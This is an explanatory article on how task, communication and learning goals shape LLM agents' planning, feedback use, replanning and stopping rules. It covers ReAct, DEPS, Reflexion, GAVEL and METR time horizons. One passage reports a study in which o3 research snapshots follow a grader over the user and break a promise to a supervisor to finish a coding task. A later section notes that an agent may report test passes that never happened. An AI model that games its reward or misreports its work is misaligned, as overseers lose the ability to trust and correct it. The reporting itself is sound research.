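# Task-completion, communication and learning goals in LLM agents, and how they shape planning and the use of feedback

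## What does it mean to give an LLM agent a goal?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, such as by answering a question or completing a half-written computer program. By itself, it only produces text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. The model writes down an action, software carries it out (by running a command, fetching a web page or moving a robot's arm), and the result is returned to the model as more text, from which it writes the next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a *harness*, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened and keeps the loop running without a person guiding each step.

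The loop needs a goal, which may be to complete a task, to give information to or get it from a person or another agent, or to explore an environment or build skills for later. The type of goal affects what the agent plans, what it has to find out after acting, and when it should stop.

### The planning loop in symbols

At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. All it has to go on is the record so far, the history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), together with the goal g. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives every possible next action a probability:

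π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

The bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of action aₜ given this history and this goal. For an LLM agent, drawing an action from the policy means letting the model write its next line, which the harness then reads as a command. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) leaves g out of its version of the formula because the instruction is already part of the history. In the household game it uses, the task is the last line of the first observation. Writing g separately lets us see what happens when only the instruction changes.

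The *planning loop* is the cycle in which an agent following this policy plans, acts, receives feedback and revises its plan until a stopping rule applies.

Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, describe the environment as a set S of possible states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. The agent never sees the state itself, only observations that may show just part of it, as when a cupboard door is shut. The agent receives the goal g as a sentence in ordinary language, which Hartmann and Koller say can refer to either a subset S_G of the states or a subset A_G of the actions. In the first case, the agent succeeds once the environment is in one of those states. In the second, it succeeds by taking one of those actions, usually submitting the right answer to a question.

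Turning a sentence into a set is often harder than the formalism suggests. Hartmann and Koller count "Checkmate the king" as a proper goal specification because it conveys what a finished game looks like, but not "Win the game", which doesn't convey this. Other instructions fall in between, such as a request to play a playlist long enough for today's workout. The agent can't tell which playlists satisfy the request until it has looked up how long the workout is, so part of its plan has to be finding out what the goal is.

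### ReAct: thought, action, observation

ReAct is an early and influential form of the loop. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of actions A by adding all of language, L, so that the agent chooses from A ∪ L. An action drawn from L is a *thought*, a line of text that doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is added to the history, so it affects every later choice. In a thought, the agent might break a goal into parts, note that one part is finished, or bring in common knowledge about where people keep things.

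They tested this in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. In one run, shortened below, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find a knife, wash it at the sink, then put it on a countertop. Likely places: cabinets, drawers, countertops. | Check the cabinets and drawers, then countertop 1 | No knife in sight |
| – | Go to countertop 2 | A knife, among other things |
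| Found one. Take it. | Take the knife | Knife in hand |
| Next, the sink. | Go to the sink and wash the knife | Knife washed |
| Now put it on a countertop. | Go to countertop 1 and put the knife down | Knife on the countertop |

Two failed runs of the same game are at least as instructive. In the first, Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the examples in the prompt. The agent found and picked up the knife, then tried to wash it while standing at a countertop. The game replied that nothing had happened. The agent made no use of this feedback and repeated the same few commands for the rest of the run, getting the same reply each time.

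In the second, the prompt's examples allowed only thoughts that restated the current goal or subgoal. The model wrote that it needed to find *a clean knife*. The instruction had not changed, but this paraphrase merged two of its steps, finding a knife and washing it. Once the agent was holding a knife, it skipped the washing, put the dirty knife on the counter, and then kept trying to put it there again.

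ReAct's best prompt succeeded in 71% of 134 unseen games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts and 53% for the best restating prompt. But on questions that needed several Wikipedia look-ups, ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly fewer than the 29.4% the same model got by reasoning from memory without actions. In a hand-labelled sample, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without actions and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck in repetition, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of the failures without actions.

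Researchers dispute why the thoughts helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which the gains in ALFWorld came from how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms hurt performance. These results seriously weaken the original explanation, but they do much less to undermine the loop itself, which is still used without worked examples. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, describes the same cycle, in which the software calls the model, performs the actions in its output, and continues until the task is complete or the user cancels. The user supplies an instruction but no sample trajectories.

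### Prompt, reward and stopping rule

People set an agent's goals in three separate places, not just in its instructions. These goals are set at different times, often by different people.

The first place is the **prompt**, which is g in the formula. It is the only one of the three that most users ever work with.

The second is the **training reward**. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually an automatic one, scores the model's outputs. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ, the numbers inside it, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A fuller formula for the policy is therefore π_θ(aₜ | hₜ, g). The reward shapes the model before the user types anything, and its effects remain in every later task.

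The third is the harness's **stopping rule**, which determines after each step whether the loop continues. In most of the environments Hartmann and Koller cover, the agent must take a special action to declare that it has finished. In some, the environment detects completion automatically, which makes the task easier. ReAct's question-answering agent ended a run with a "finish" action containing its answer. Yao and colleagues also capped runs at seven steps for question answering and five for checking claims, because they found that more steps didn't help.

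Recent coding agents let the user write the stopping rule. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a Claude Code user can type a completion condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing. This starts the work, and after each turn a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation and judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, Claude Code starts another turn, with the smaller model's reason for its judgment as guidance. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, in which the goal text serves as both the opening prompt and the criterion for being done. OpenAI advises users to include in that text what Codex should achieve, what it should leave alone, how it should check its progress, and when it should stop.

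Even when one sentence serves as both prompt and stopping rule, the loop may not stop when the task is done. The evaluator in Claude Code sees only the transcript and can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic tells users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. If the tests pass but the transcript doesn't show it, the loop may continue, and if the agent reports a pass that never happened, the loop may end too early. Limits on effort also make the stopping rule looser than the user's goal of working code. Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which means the condition can be met while the tests still fail. The Codex version, at its release, also stopped looping when it had used up its token budget, the amount of text it may process (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*).

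Disagreement between the prompt and the reward is harder to see, because nobody can read the reward directly from the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for it in OpenAI's o3, using snapshots from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. In one hand-picked transcript, the user asks for an odd number, while a block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model follows the grader instead of the user.

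A single transcript is weak evidence, so they also measured how much the grader's supposed preferences affected the model's behaviour. They took two copies of the same snapshot and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. If the grader's preferences had no influence, the model should behave much the same in both versions, or lean towards what the leadership prefers. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

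The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the course of training. The prompt can't explain this, since both copies got the same task. At least in this run, reinforcement learning gave the model something to aim for besides its instructions. However, on the early snapshot both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more prominent regardless of what they attributed to the grader. The numbers also come from research snapshots, so they can't be applied to a model with safety training.

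### Three kinds of goal

What a goal is for is a separate question from where people set it. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), first released in August 2023 and later revised, is the most useful starting point for this question. One question it considers about an agent's actions is what outcome they are meant to have, and it gives three representative answers without claiming that the list is complete.

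*Task completion* is the most familiar kind of goal. The agent tries to achieve a stated result, and each action contributes to it. The survey's examples are crafting an iron pickaxe in Minecraft and completing a function in a program.

An agent with a *communication* goal acts to share information or collaborate. In ChatDev, for example, several agents develop software together by exchanging messages. Inner Monologue, a robot planner, also has this kind of goal: it talks with people and adjusts its actions to what they tell it.

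The third kind of goal is *environment exploration*, in which the agent aims to learn about unfamiliar surroundings and has to balance trying new things against using what it already knows. The example here is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that tries out unknown skills and keeps refining the code that carries them out.

The third label is too narrow for its example, Voyager, which improves its skills as well as exploring. An agent could do either without the other. It could map a building without getting better at opening doors, or practise on a single door without exploring further. Both activities are useful for tasks the agent hasn't received yet. The term *learning goal* covers both, and means a goal of finding out how an environment works or of gaining and improving skills for later use. This kind of learning needn't change the model's weights. Voyager keeps descriptions of its skills,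 and the code for them, in a memory outside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise see a growing role for learning while a model is in use, after a long period in which the field concentrated on learning during training.

Van Duijn and colleagues instead split agents by use, into those that assist people and those that interact with one another. Hartmann and Koller's division into world states and answers is about how to check success, and they restrict it to tasks that one agent can solve without a person's involvement, which excludes most communication. The survey's division is more useful for questions about planning, because a planner has to know what an action is supposed to achieve.

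Wang and colleagues' survey classifies the aims of actions rather than types of agent, as its examples show. The iron pickaxe example, listed under task completion, comes from Voyager, which also appears under exploration. The software function example, also listed under task completion, comes from ChatDev, which appears again under communication. One agent can have all three aims within a few minutes. For example, it might ask a colleague what a file is for, try an unfamiliar command to see what it does, and then fix the bug.

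### Where feedback comes from

Feedback is information that reaches the agent after it acts. Some planners write the whole plan in advance without it. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why this fails on long tasks. Writing a flawless plan at the start requires foreseeing every precondition, which is extremely difficult, and even a good plan may become impossible to carry out if the environment changes unexpectedly. They group planners that do use feedback by where the feedback comes from.

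**The environment** supplies observations, error messages and signals that a task is complete. In ReAct this is the third column of the table above. The amount of detail matters. DEPS, which describes another Minecraft agent, argues that an agent often can't correct a plan if it learns only that a task failed, so its agent also receives the reasons for the failure.

People supply judgements, preferences and facts that the agent can't observe. Wang and colleagues call this feedback subjective, and say it brings an agent closer to human values and reduces the false statements that models make up.

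**Models** supply criticism, and the critic may be the agent's own model or a separate one. In the simplest version, a model writes a draft, comments on it, revises it in response, and repeats until some condition is met. Reflexion, which saves such criticism for later attempts, replaced the usual numerical score with a written account of what went wrong. The evaluator in Claude Code also supplies criticism, since it returns a reason with each verdict.

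The line between feedback from the environment and feedback from a model is not always clear. Wang and colleagues count Voyager's "self-verification" as environmental feedback, although the verdict comes from a model looking at the environment's state. This matters whenever an agent's feedback looks objective, because a model's judgment that a pickaxe is in the inventory can differ from the game engine's record, and only the model's judgment can be swayed by argument.

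### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

A robot in a kitchen it has never seen before can illustrate these ideas. It has a camera, an arm, a microphone and a speaker, and an LLM chooses its actions. Most of the cupboards are shut. There is soup in the fridge, several bowls are on a shelf, and the robot's owner is in the next room. The robot receives one of three instructions.

The instruction "Heat the soup" gives a robot a task-completion goal. The robot succeeds when the kitchen is in any state where the soup is hot. The instruction doesn't specify how hot the soup must be or which pan it must be in.

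*Find out which bowl the owner wants* is a communication goal. The robot succeeds when it gets information that only the owner has at the start, which doesn't require moving anything in the kitchen.

The instruction *Learn what the kitchen contains* gives the robot a learning goal. The robot succeeds to the extent that it will know where the pans are and which knob controls which burner the next time it uses the kitchen. Working out how to open a stiff cupboard also counts, if the robot can do it again tomorrow. The instruction doesn't specify how much the robot has to learn.

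## How does an agent plan when it must finish a task?

An agent with a task-completion goal usually has to work out the steps itself. One way is *backward decomposition*. The planner starts with the result and identifies what it requires, then what each of those requirements needs, until it reaches things the agent can do immediately.

### Working backwards from an iron pickaxe

Minecraft suits the method well, because players make nearly everything in it out of something else. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots and two sticks, put together at a crafting table. Ingots come from iron ore heated in a furnace. Iron ore yields nothing unless the player mines it with a stone pickaxe or better, and both a stone pickaxe and a furnace take cobblestone. Cobblestone also needs a pickaxe, but a wooden one will do, and wood is something a player can collect by hand. Read in the other direction,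 this chain is a plan:

| Step | Action | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chop 4 logs | Nothing |
| 2 | Make 16 planks | 4 logs |
| 3 | Make a crafting table and 8 sticks | 8 planks |
| 4 | Make a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, crafting table |
| 5 | Mine 11 cobblestone | Wooden pickaxe |
| 6 | Make a stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks, crafting table |
| 7 | Make a furnace | 8 cobblestone, crafting table |
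| 8 | Mine 3 iron ore | Stone pickaxe |
| 9 | Smelt 3 ingots | 3 ore, furnace, 2 planks as fuel |
| 10 | Make the iron pickaxe | 3 ingots, 2 sticks, crafting table |

The requirements fix only part of the order. Steps 6 and 7 could swap places, but step 8 can't come before step 6.

Now suppose the planner had forgotten step 6. The agent hits the iron ore with its wooden pickaxe and gets nothing. It only needs to mine three more cobblestone, make the stone pickaxe, and go back to the ore. Steps 9 and 10 stay the same. If the agent instead falls into lava just before step 8 and loses everything it was carrying, it has to start again from the logs, although any crafting table or furnace it has already placed will still be there. *Replanning*, which means changing the remaining steps because of feedback, should keep whatever is still valid and go back only as far as the nearest requirement that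 is now unmet.

To correct a failed step, the agent has to know which requirement it didn't meet. For example, the feedback "No ore collected" could mean that the agent used the wrong tool or that it missed the block.

### Why the reason for a failure matters

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, built DEPS, a Minecraft agent, to address this problem. Its plans look like short programs in which each step lists the materials and tool it needs. When a step fails, software turns the game's data into a description of what the agent is carrying and what just happened. The model compares this description with the step's requirements, explains what was wrong with the plan, and writes a new one. When the requirements leave several subgoals available, a separate network, the selector, estimates how long each would take from the agent's position and picks the quickest.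 For example, it would choose a nearby acacia tree over an oak in another region.

DEPS succeeded 49% of the time on average across 71 tasks, or 39% without the selector. Inner Monologue, whose planner receives success reports and scene descriptions but doesn't have to explain failures, succeeded 22% of the time. It also ran on a different OpenAI model, so the gap can't be attributed to the explanations alone. Code as Policies ran on the same model as DEPS and reached 26%, but it also differs from DEPS in ways other than the explanations.

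More rounds of replanning also helped. On basic tasks, such as making a wooden door, the success rate rose from 29% with the first plan alone to 51% with one revision and 80% with five. The success rate on tasks that needed iron stayed below 3% even with five revisions. It reached 13% only when the agent could keep revising until the model's context was full, after seven or eight rounds.

In DEPS an explanation serves only the current attempt, but in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) the agent carries lessons into the next one. After each failure, the model reads the record of what it did and writes a short reflection. The harness stores the reflection, resets the environment and starts another attempt with the last few reflections in the prompt.

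A written lesson can apparently help an agent even when its account of the failure is partly wrong. In one ALFWorld game, the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 to look for a lamp and tried to use one that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That diagnosis is doubtful, since both were on the same desk. But the agent also noted where the lamp was, and on its second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

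The agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games over 12 rounds of attempts. A version that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from a smaller experiment on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. When it could also write its own tests, see the results and try again, it still solved 60%. Adding a written explanation of each failure raised this to 68%. Explanations without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and kept editing it. The gain from 60% to 68% is only four problems, so this is weak evidence. However, a similar test on questions about Wikipedia articles also found that explanations added eight percentage points over only showing the agent its previous attempt.

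Reflection didn't improve the score of a much weaker model, which was 26% with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. Success there required trying quite different searches, and explaining why the last search failed didn't help the agent come up with a new one.

Both systems ran on GPT-4 and older OpenAI models, so their scores don't show what agents can do today. Some newer systems, such as the Claude Code evaluator, still return a reason along with a failure.

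### Four ways to carry out a plan

Even a good plan can leave open who checks the results and when. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four planning modes, each with its own control flow, the order in which the harness calls the model and carries out actions. The kitchen robot could use any of them to heat the soup.

With a *predefined* plan, the model writes out every step before the robot moves, such as opening the fridge, taking out the soup and fetching the pan from the lower cupboard. The harness runs these steps in order and never prompts the model for a new plan. If the pan is somewhere else, the plan has no step for finding it.

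A *sequential* plan starts the same way, but the harness carries out only the first step. The model then receives the result and revises the rest of the plan, and the cycle repeats until no steps are left. If the robot found the lower cupboard empty, it would add a step to look in the next one.

In a *hierarchical* plan, one model call acts as an orchestrator. It splits the task into subgoals, such as getting the soup and finding a pan, and splits those into steps. It then assigns each piece to a worker, which is another model call, and combines the results.

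With *search*, the model writes up to four competing plans, perhaps one for each place the pan might be. The harness carries out each plan, resetting the environment each time, and a judge model picks the most promising attempt using criteria drawn from the task. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but a robot that spills the soup during the first plan in a real kitchen can't undo the spill to try the second.

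### Do agents follow their own plans?

Oota and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agent ran in a ReAct loop with no explicit plan. In the second, the model chose one of the four modes and wrote a plan, which went into the prompt of the same loop, but the agent didn't have to follow it. In the third, the model chose a mode and the harness sent the task to the control flow built for that mode. They also ran every task in all four modes to see what each mode could achieve.

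The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld (134 tasks) consists of household games, Mind2Web (1,341) and WebArena (204) consist of tasks on websites, and in SWE-bench Verified (500) the agent fixes real issues reported by users of open-source software. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, all open models that are less capable than the strongest systems. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. From the second column of figures onwards, they are task success rates. The "best mode" is the one that scored highest, identified after the results were in.

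| Benchmark and model | Kept to plan order | No plan | Plan in prompt | Best mode, enforced | Model's own choice, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 27 | 44 | 48 | 92 (search) | 72 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 24 | 54 | 54 | 80 (search) | 67 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 22 | 11 | 15 | 60 (hierarchical) | 56 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 25 | 38 | 36 | 44 (hierarchical) | 42 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 24 | 18 | 22 | 33 (hierarchical) | 31 |
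| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12 | 13 | 13 | 29 (hierarchical) | 26 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 68 | 46 | 47 | 58 (search) | 46 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 42 | 33 | 34 | 58 (search) | 40 |
| WebArena, Gemma | 61 | 32 | 30 | 38 (hierarchical) | 43 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 45 | 6 | 4 | 6 (search) | 5 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 36 | 4 | 4 | 5 (search) | 3 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | 28 | 5 | 4 | 15 (predefined) | 11 |

The first column of figures comes from the second condition, in which agents mostly did not follow their plans. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, but the full results include a lower figure of 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench. Agents followed their plans more often on WebArena.

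Agents followed longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to the planned order of steps in 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Some decline is expected because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent that follows each step with 80% reliability will get through a four-step plan 41% of the time and an eight-step plan 17% of the time, but the decline on ALFWorld was steeper.

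These percentages are rough. A program matched planned steps to actions, allowing extra actions in between. Two people checked 100 of its cases and agreed with each other only 71% of the time. After correcting for chance, the program agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Leaving a plan isn't necessarily a mistake. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, the agent kept to its plan in 27% of runs but succeeded in 48%, so at least a fifth of all runs succeeded after departing from the plan.

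Enforcing a plan can help an agent complete more tasks. Enforcing the best control flow raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The benefit was greatest on longer tasks. On Mind2Web, however, DeepSeek did no better with any mode than with the plain loop. Putting a plan in the prompt hardly helped, and in several cases success was slightly lower than with no plan.

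The jump to 92% overstates the effect of following a plan, because search made about three attempts at each task and the plain agent made one. When Oota and colleagues gave the plain agent three attempts and the same judge, search still led by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld. The hierarchical mode, which doesn't use competing attempts, also reached 84% there with DeepSeek. So the control flow seems to matter a great deal, at least for models of this size on ALFWorld.

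The quality of the written plan mattered little. A judge model rated DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans 2.84 out of 3 in the second condition and 2.53 for the search plans, but the agent succeeded about half as often with the higher-rated plans. Within each mode, the ratings had almost no correlation with success.

The models were poor at choosing a mode. In 11 of the 12 rows above, letting the model choose a mode for each task did worse than using the best single mode for every task. (The paper says this happened in every case, but Gemma on WebArena is an exception.) Oota and colleagues tested whether the choices suited particular tasks by shuffling them among the tasks, so that each mode was still used the same number of times. Success stayed about the same. Letting the model think before choosing didn't reliably help. Showing it examples of tasks paired with modes helped by 16 percentage points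 in the best case and by much less on the other benchmarks.

Choosing a mode for each task may not be worth much. An ideal chooser, which always picked a mode that worked, would beat the best single mode on every benchmark, but it benefits from having four attempts to pick from. Retrying the best single mode three times closed nearly all of the gap on the three benchmarks where this was tested. A developer would probably gain more by testing which mode suits a model and environment, and then sticking to it.

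### How often should an agent replan?

An agent can replan after every step (the sequential mode), never replan (the predefined mode), or write a full plan and replan only when something goes wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, highlights a direct test of the third option in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026).

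In the notation used earlier, a step-by-step agent draws each action from π(aₜ | hₜ, g). A full-plan agent draws the whole sequence at the start, from the goal alone:

(a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(· | g)

If step k fails, the agent makes a new plan for the remaining steps, based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. Both agents therefore have the same information when they replan, but they differ in how often they use it.

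Otani and colleagues compared full-plan and step-by-step agents, using four models and giving both kinds of agent the same tools and examples. The questions required several look-ups in a database or Wikipedia, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. On one database benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.4% of questions correctly with full plans and 80.6% step by step, but the step-by-step agent processed nearly three times as much text because each new call to the model repeats the tool descriptions and the history. In most other combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was similar and the full-plan agent processed between a quarter and half as much text. Questions with longer chains of look-ups were harder for both agents, and neither was clearly better at handling unreliable tools.

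There were exceptions in both directions. Qwen3 did 10 points better step by step on the Wikipedia questions. Gemini 3 Flash did 15 and 17 points worse step by step on two database benchmarks, apparently because it got stuck. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini repeated an identical tool call in 46% of step-by-step runs, compared with 6% of runs with full plans. Yao and colleagues saw the same failure in the agent that kept trying to wash a knife at a countertop. Otani and colleagues suspect that rewriting the whole remaining plan pushes the model to reconsider its approach, while choosing one action at a time makes it more likely to try the same thing again.

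Full plans suit these tasks because the databases don't change while the agent works, and a failed look-up is easy to detect because it returns nothing. But an agent that replans only on errors won't notice a look-up that returns the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues take the result as a challenge to replanning at every step by default. They think it would take a cleaner test to establish that the right replanning frequency depends on how predictable the environment is.

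Planning gives mixed results in less predictable settings. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play Crafter, a simplified Minecraft, and find its way through a partly visible graph. They varied how often it wrote a new plan, from every step to never, and in both environments it did best somewhere in between. In the graph, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most, which suggests that it kept changing its plan.

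They describe the choice as a trade-off. An agent should replan when

E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Here V is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows a given plan, and E is the average over the new plans it might write. The terms on the right are the drawbacks of writing a new plan: the text the model has to produce, the time this takes, and the harm done by switching plans too often. The left side tends to grow as the current plan goes out of date, or after a surprise. The agent never calculates any of this. Telling models to plan "only when necessary" didn't work, since they mostly either always planned or never did.

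Paglieri and colleagues got better results by training a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it on examples that mixed steps with and without planning, then used reinforcement learning with a small penalty for the length of plans. The trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model while producing 85% less text. When they skipped the examples and used only reinforcement learning, an agent that could plan did worse than one that couldn't.

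*PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, reports that an agent also built on Llama 3.1 8B did best when it updated its plan at every step of a simple navigation game. Updating every five steps cut its success rate by about 15% and made its routes longer. But the agent had trained with updates at every step, so it hadn't practised the other settings. The result is stronger evidence against changing an agent's planning frequency after training than for training with any particular frequency.

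Time also matters more outside games. Crafter pauses while the agent thinks, so slow planning has no penalty there, but a robot's surroundings keep changing. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that replanning gets slower as a task goes on, because the prompt fills up with observations, failures and messages from other agents. Its controller, BRACE, therefore decides at each possible replanning point whether to replan, and limits the text and time for each call it allows.

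### Where errors enter, and what replanning repairs

Replanning can fix only some of an agent's errors, because a better plan won't help much if the agent can't carry out the steps. In Minecraft, many of the errors came from carrying out the steps. Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran DEPS in a text-only version of the game, where a correct instruction to mine or craft always works. Its success rate on tasks that needed iron was 70% there, compared with 13% in the ordinary game.

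On websites, problems can start earlier, because the agent has to plan before it has seen the pages. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares agents' plans with human ones before and after a round of replanning. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that perfectly matched the human plan fell from 61% to 56%, and the new plans had more superfluous steps. Even so, agents completed substantially more of their subgoals with the new plans. These plans fitted the website better, which is another reason not to judge a plan by how it reads.

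*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a planner for household robots, makes it possible to separate errors that a model can fix when told about them from errors that it can't. It gives the robot a graph that records where things are and what each action requires and changes. Before the robot moves, software checks the model's plan against this graph and stops at the first step that wouldn't work. If the failure has an obvious correction, the software makes it. For example, it adds a step to walk to a cup that is too far away to grasp, or steps to walk to a closed cupboard and open it if the cup is inside. The software sends only the other failures back to the model.

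They tested the parts separately on 100 simulated tasks that took about 12 actions each, using two small models:

| Method | Qwen3-4B: success | Model calls | Qwen3-8B: success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no checks | 22% | 1 | 41% | 1 |
| Failures returned to the model | 55% | 3.4 | 76% | 2.7 |
| Corrections by rule only | 68% | 1 | 76% | 1 |
| Rules first, then the model | 89% | 1.7 | 92% | 1.5 |

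Returning failures to the model clearly helps. But the smaller model still failed nearly half the tasks after up to five tries, even with a specific description of the error each time. A small model can receive an error message saying that the robot is too far from the cup and still omit the step that moves it closer. Rules fix that kind of error every time, without another call to the model.

In a second experiment, with several tasks per instruction, a planner that used only rules also fell short. It worked only from differences between the current graph and the desired one, and it failed whenever an object had to end up cooked, washed or dried. For example, cleaning a plate requires the dishwasher, but the dishwasher isn't part of the difference between a dirty plate and a clean one, so the language model supplies that step.

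Larger models still need checks. On a set of 100 of these multi-task instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 25% of the time without GAVEL and 99% with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 39% to 99%. Their planning time barely changed, so the rules must have made most of the repairs. Unlike the small models, the larger ones might be able to fix most of the errors themselves if failures were returned to them without the rules, but Wang, Hsu and colleagues didn't report results for that setup.

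With the rules in place, most of the remaining errors occurred before planning began. Of the 38 instructions that Qwen3-8B still failed in the larger experiment, 21 went wrong because the system misidentified the objects in the instruction, which replanning can't fix, and only 5 because the plan couldn't be carried out. The simulation also assumes that an action works whenever its listed requirements hold. A real gripper can fail to grasp a cup within reach, and the graph would still show the robot holding it.

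## How does an agent decide that a task is finished?

A *success check* is any test, sensor, person or model used to judge whether a step or a whole task has succeeded. An agent with a task-completion goal works until a check passes, so a faulty check can make it stop at the wrong time. GAVEL's graph, for example, is an imperfect check because it can show a robot holding a cup that its gripper has missed.

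In Hartmann and Koller's notation, the user wants the environment to end up in one of the states in S_G. The check accepts its own set of states, S_C, and the two sets rarely match. Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and every test uses dates from 2025. A function that ignores leap years gets a false pass, because the resulting state is in S_C but outside S_G, and the agent stops too early. If one of the tests instead requires an error message with a particular wording, it may reject a function that does everything the user needs, and the agent keeps changing code that already works.

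Agents that write software usually check it by running tests. Tests take little enough compute to run after every edit, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down, and an agent that writes its own tests can build the same misunderstanding into the tests and the code. The agent can also review its own work, which helps with things that are hard to test, such as whether a web page looks good. Alternatively, the harness can give the review to a separate model, which takes more compute but doesn't start from the first agent's view of its own work. Robots often need sensors or people to check whether a task is finished.

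### Agents are taking on longer tasks

A check can miss more in a longer task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a *time horizon* to measure how long a task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

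METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was added in August 2025. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The original plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that should take people far longer, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

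A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

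The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The horizons also depend on how the work is checked. METR's standard tasks have clear success criteria and can be scored by software, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task,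 up from clearly below it a year earlier. OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

### A list of features that all start as failures

A project that takes a person days can exceed a model's *context window*, the amount of text the model can process at once. The harness may then have to start a new session, where the model's only information about earlier sessions is what it can find in files.

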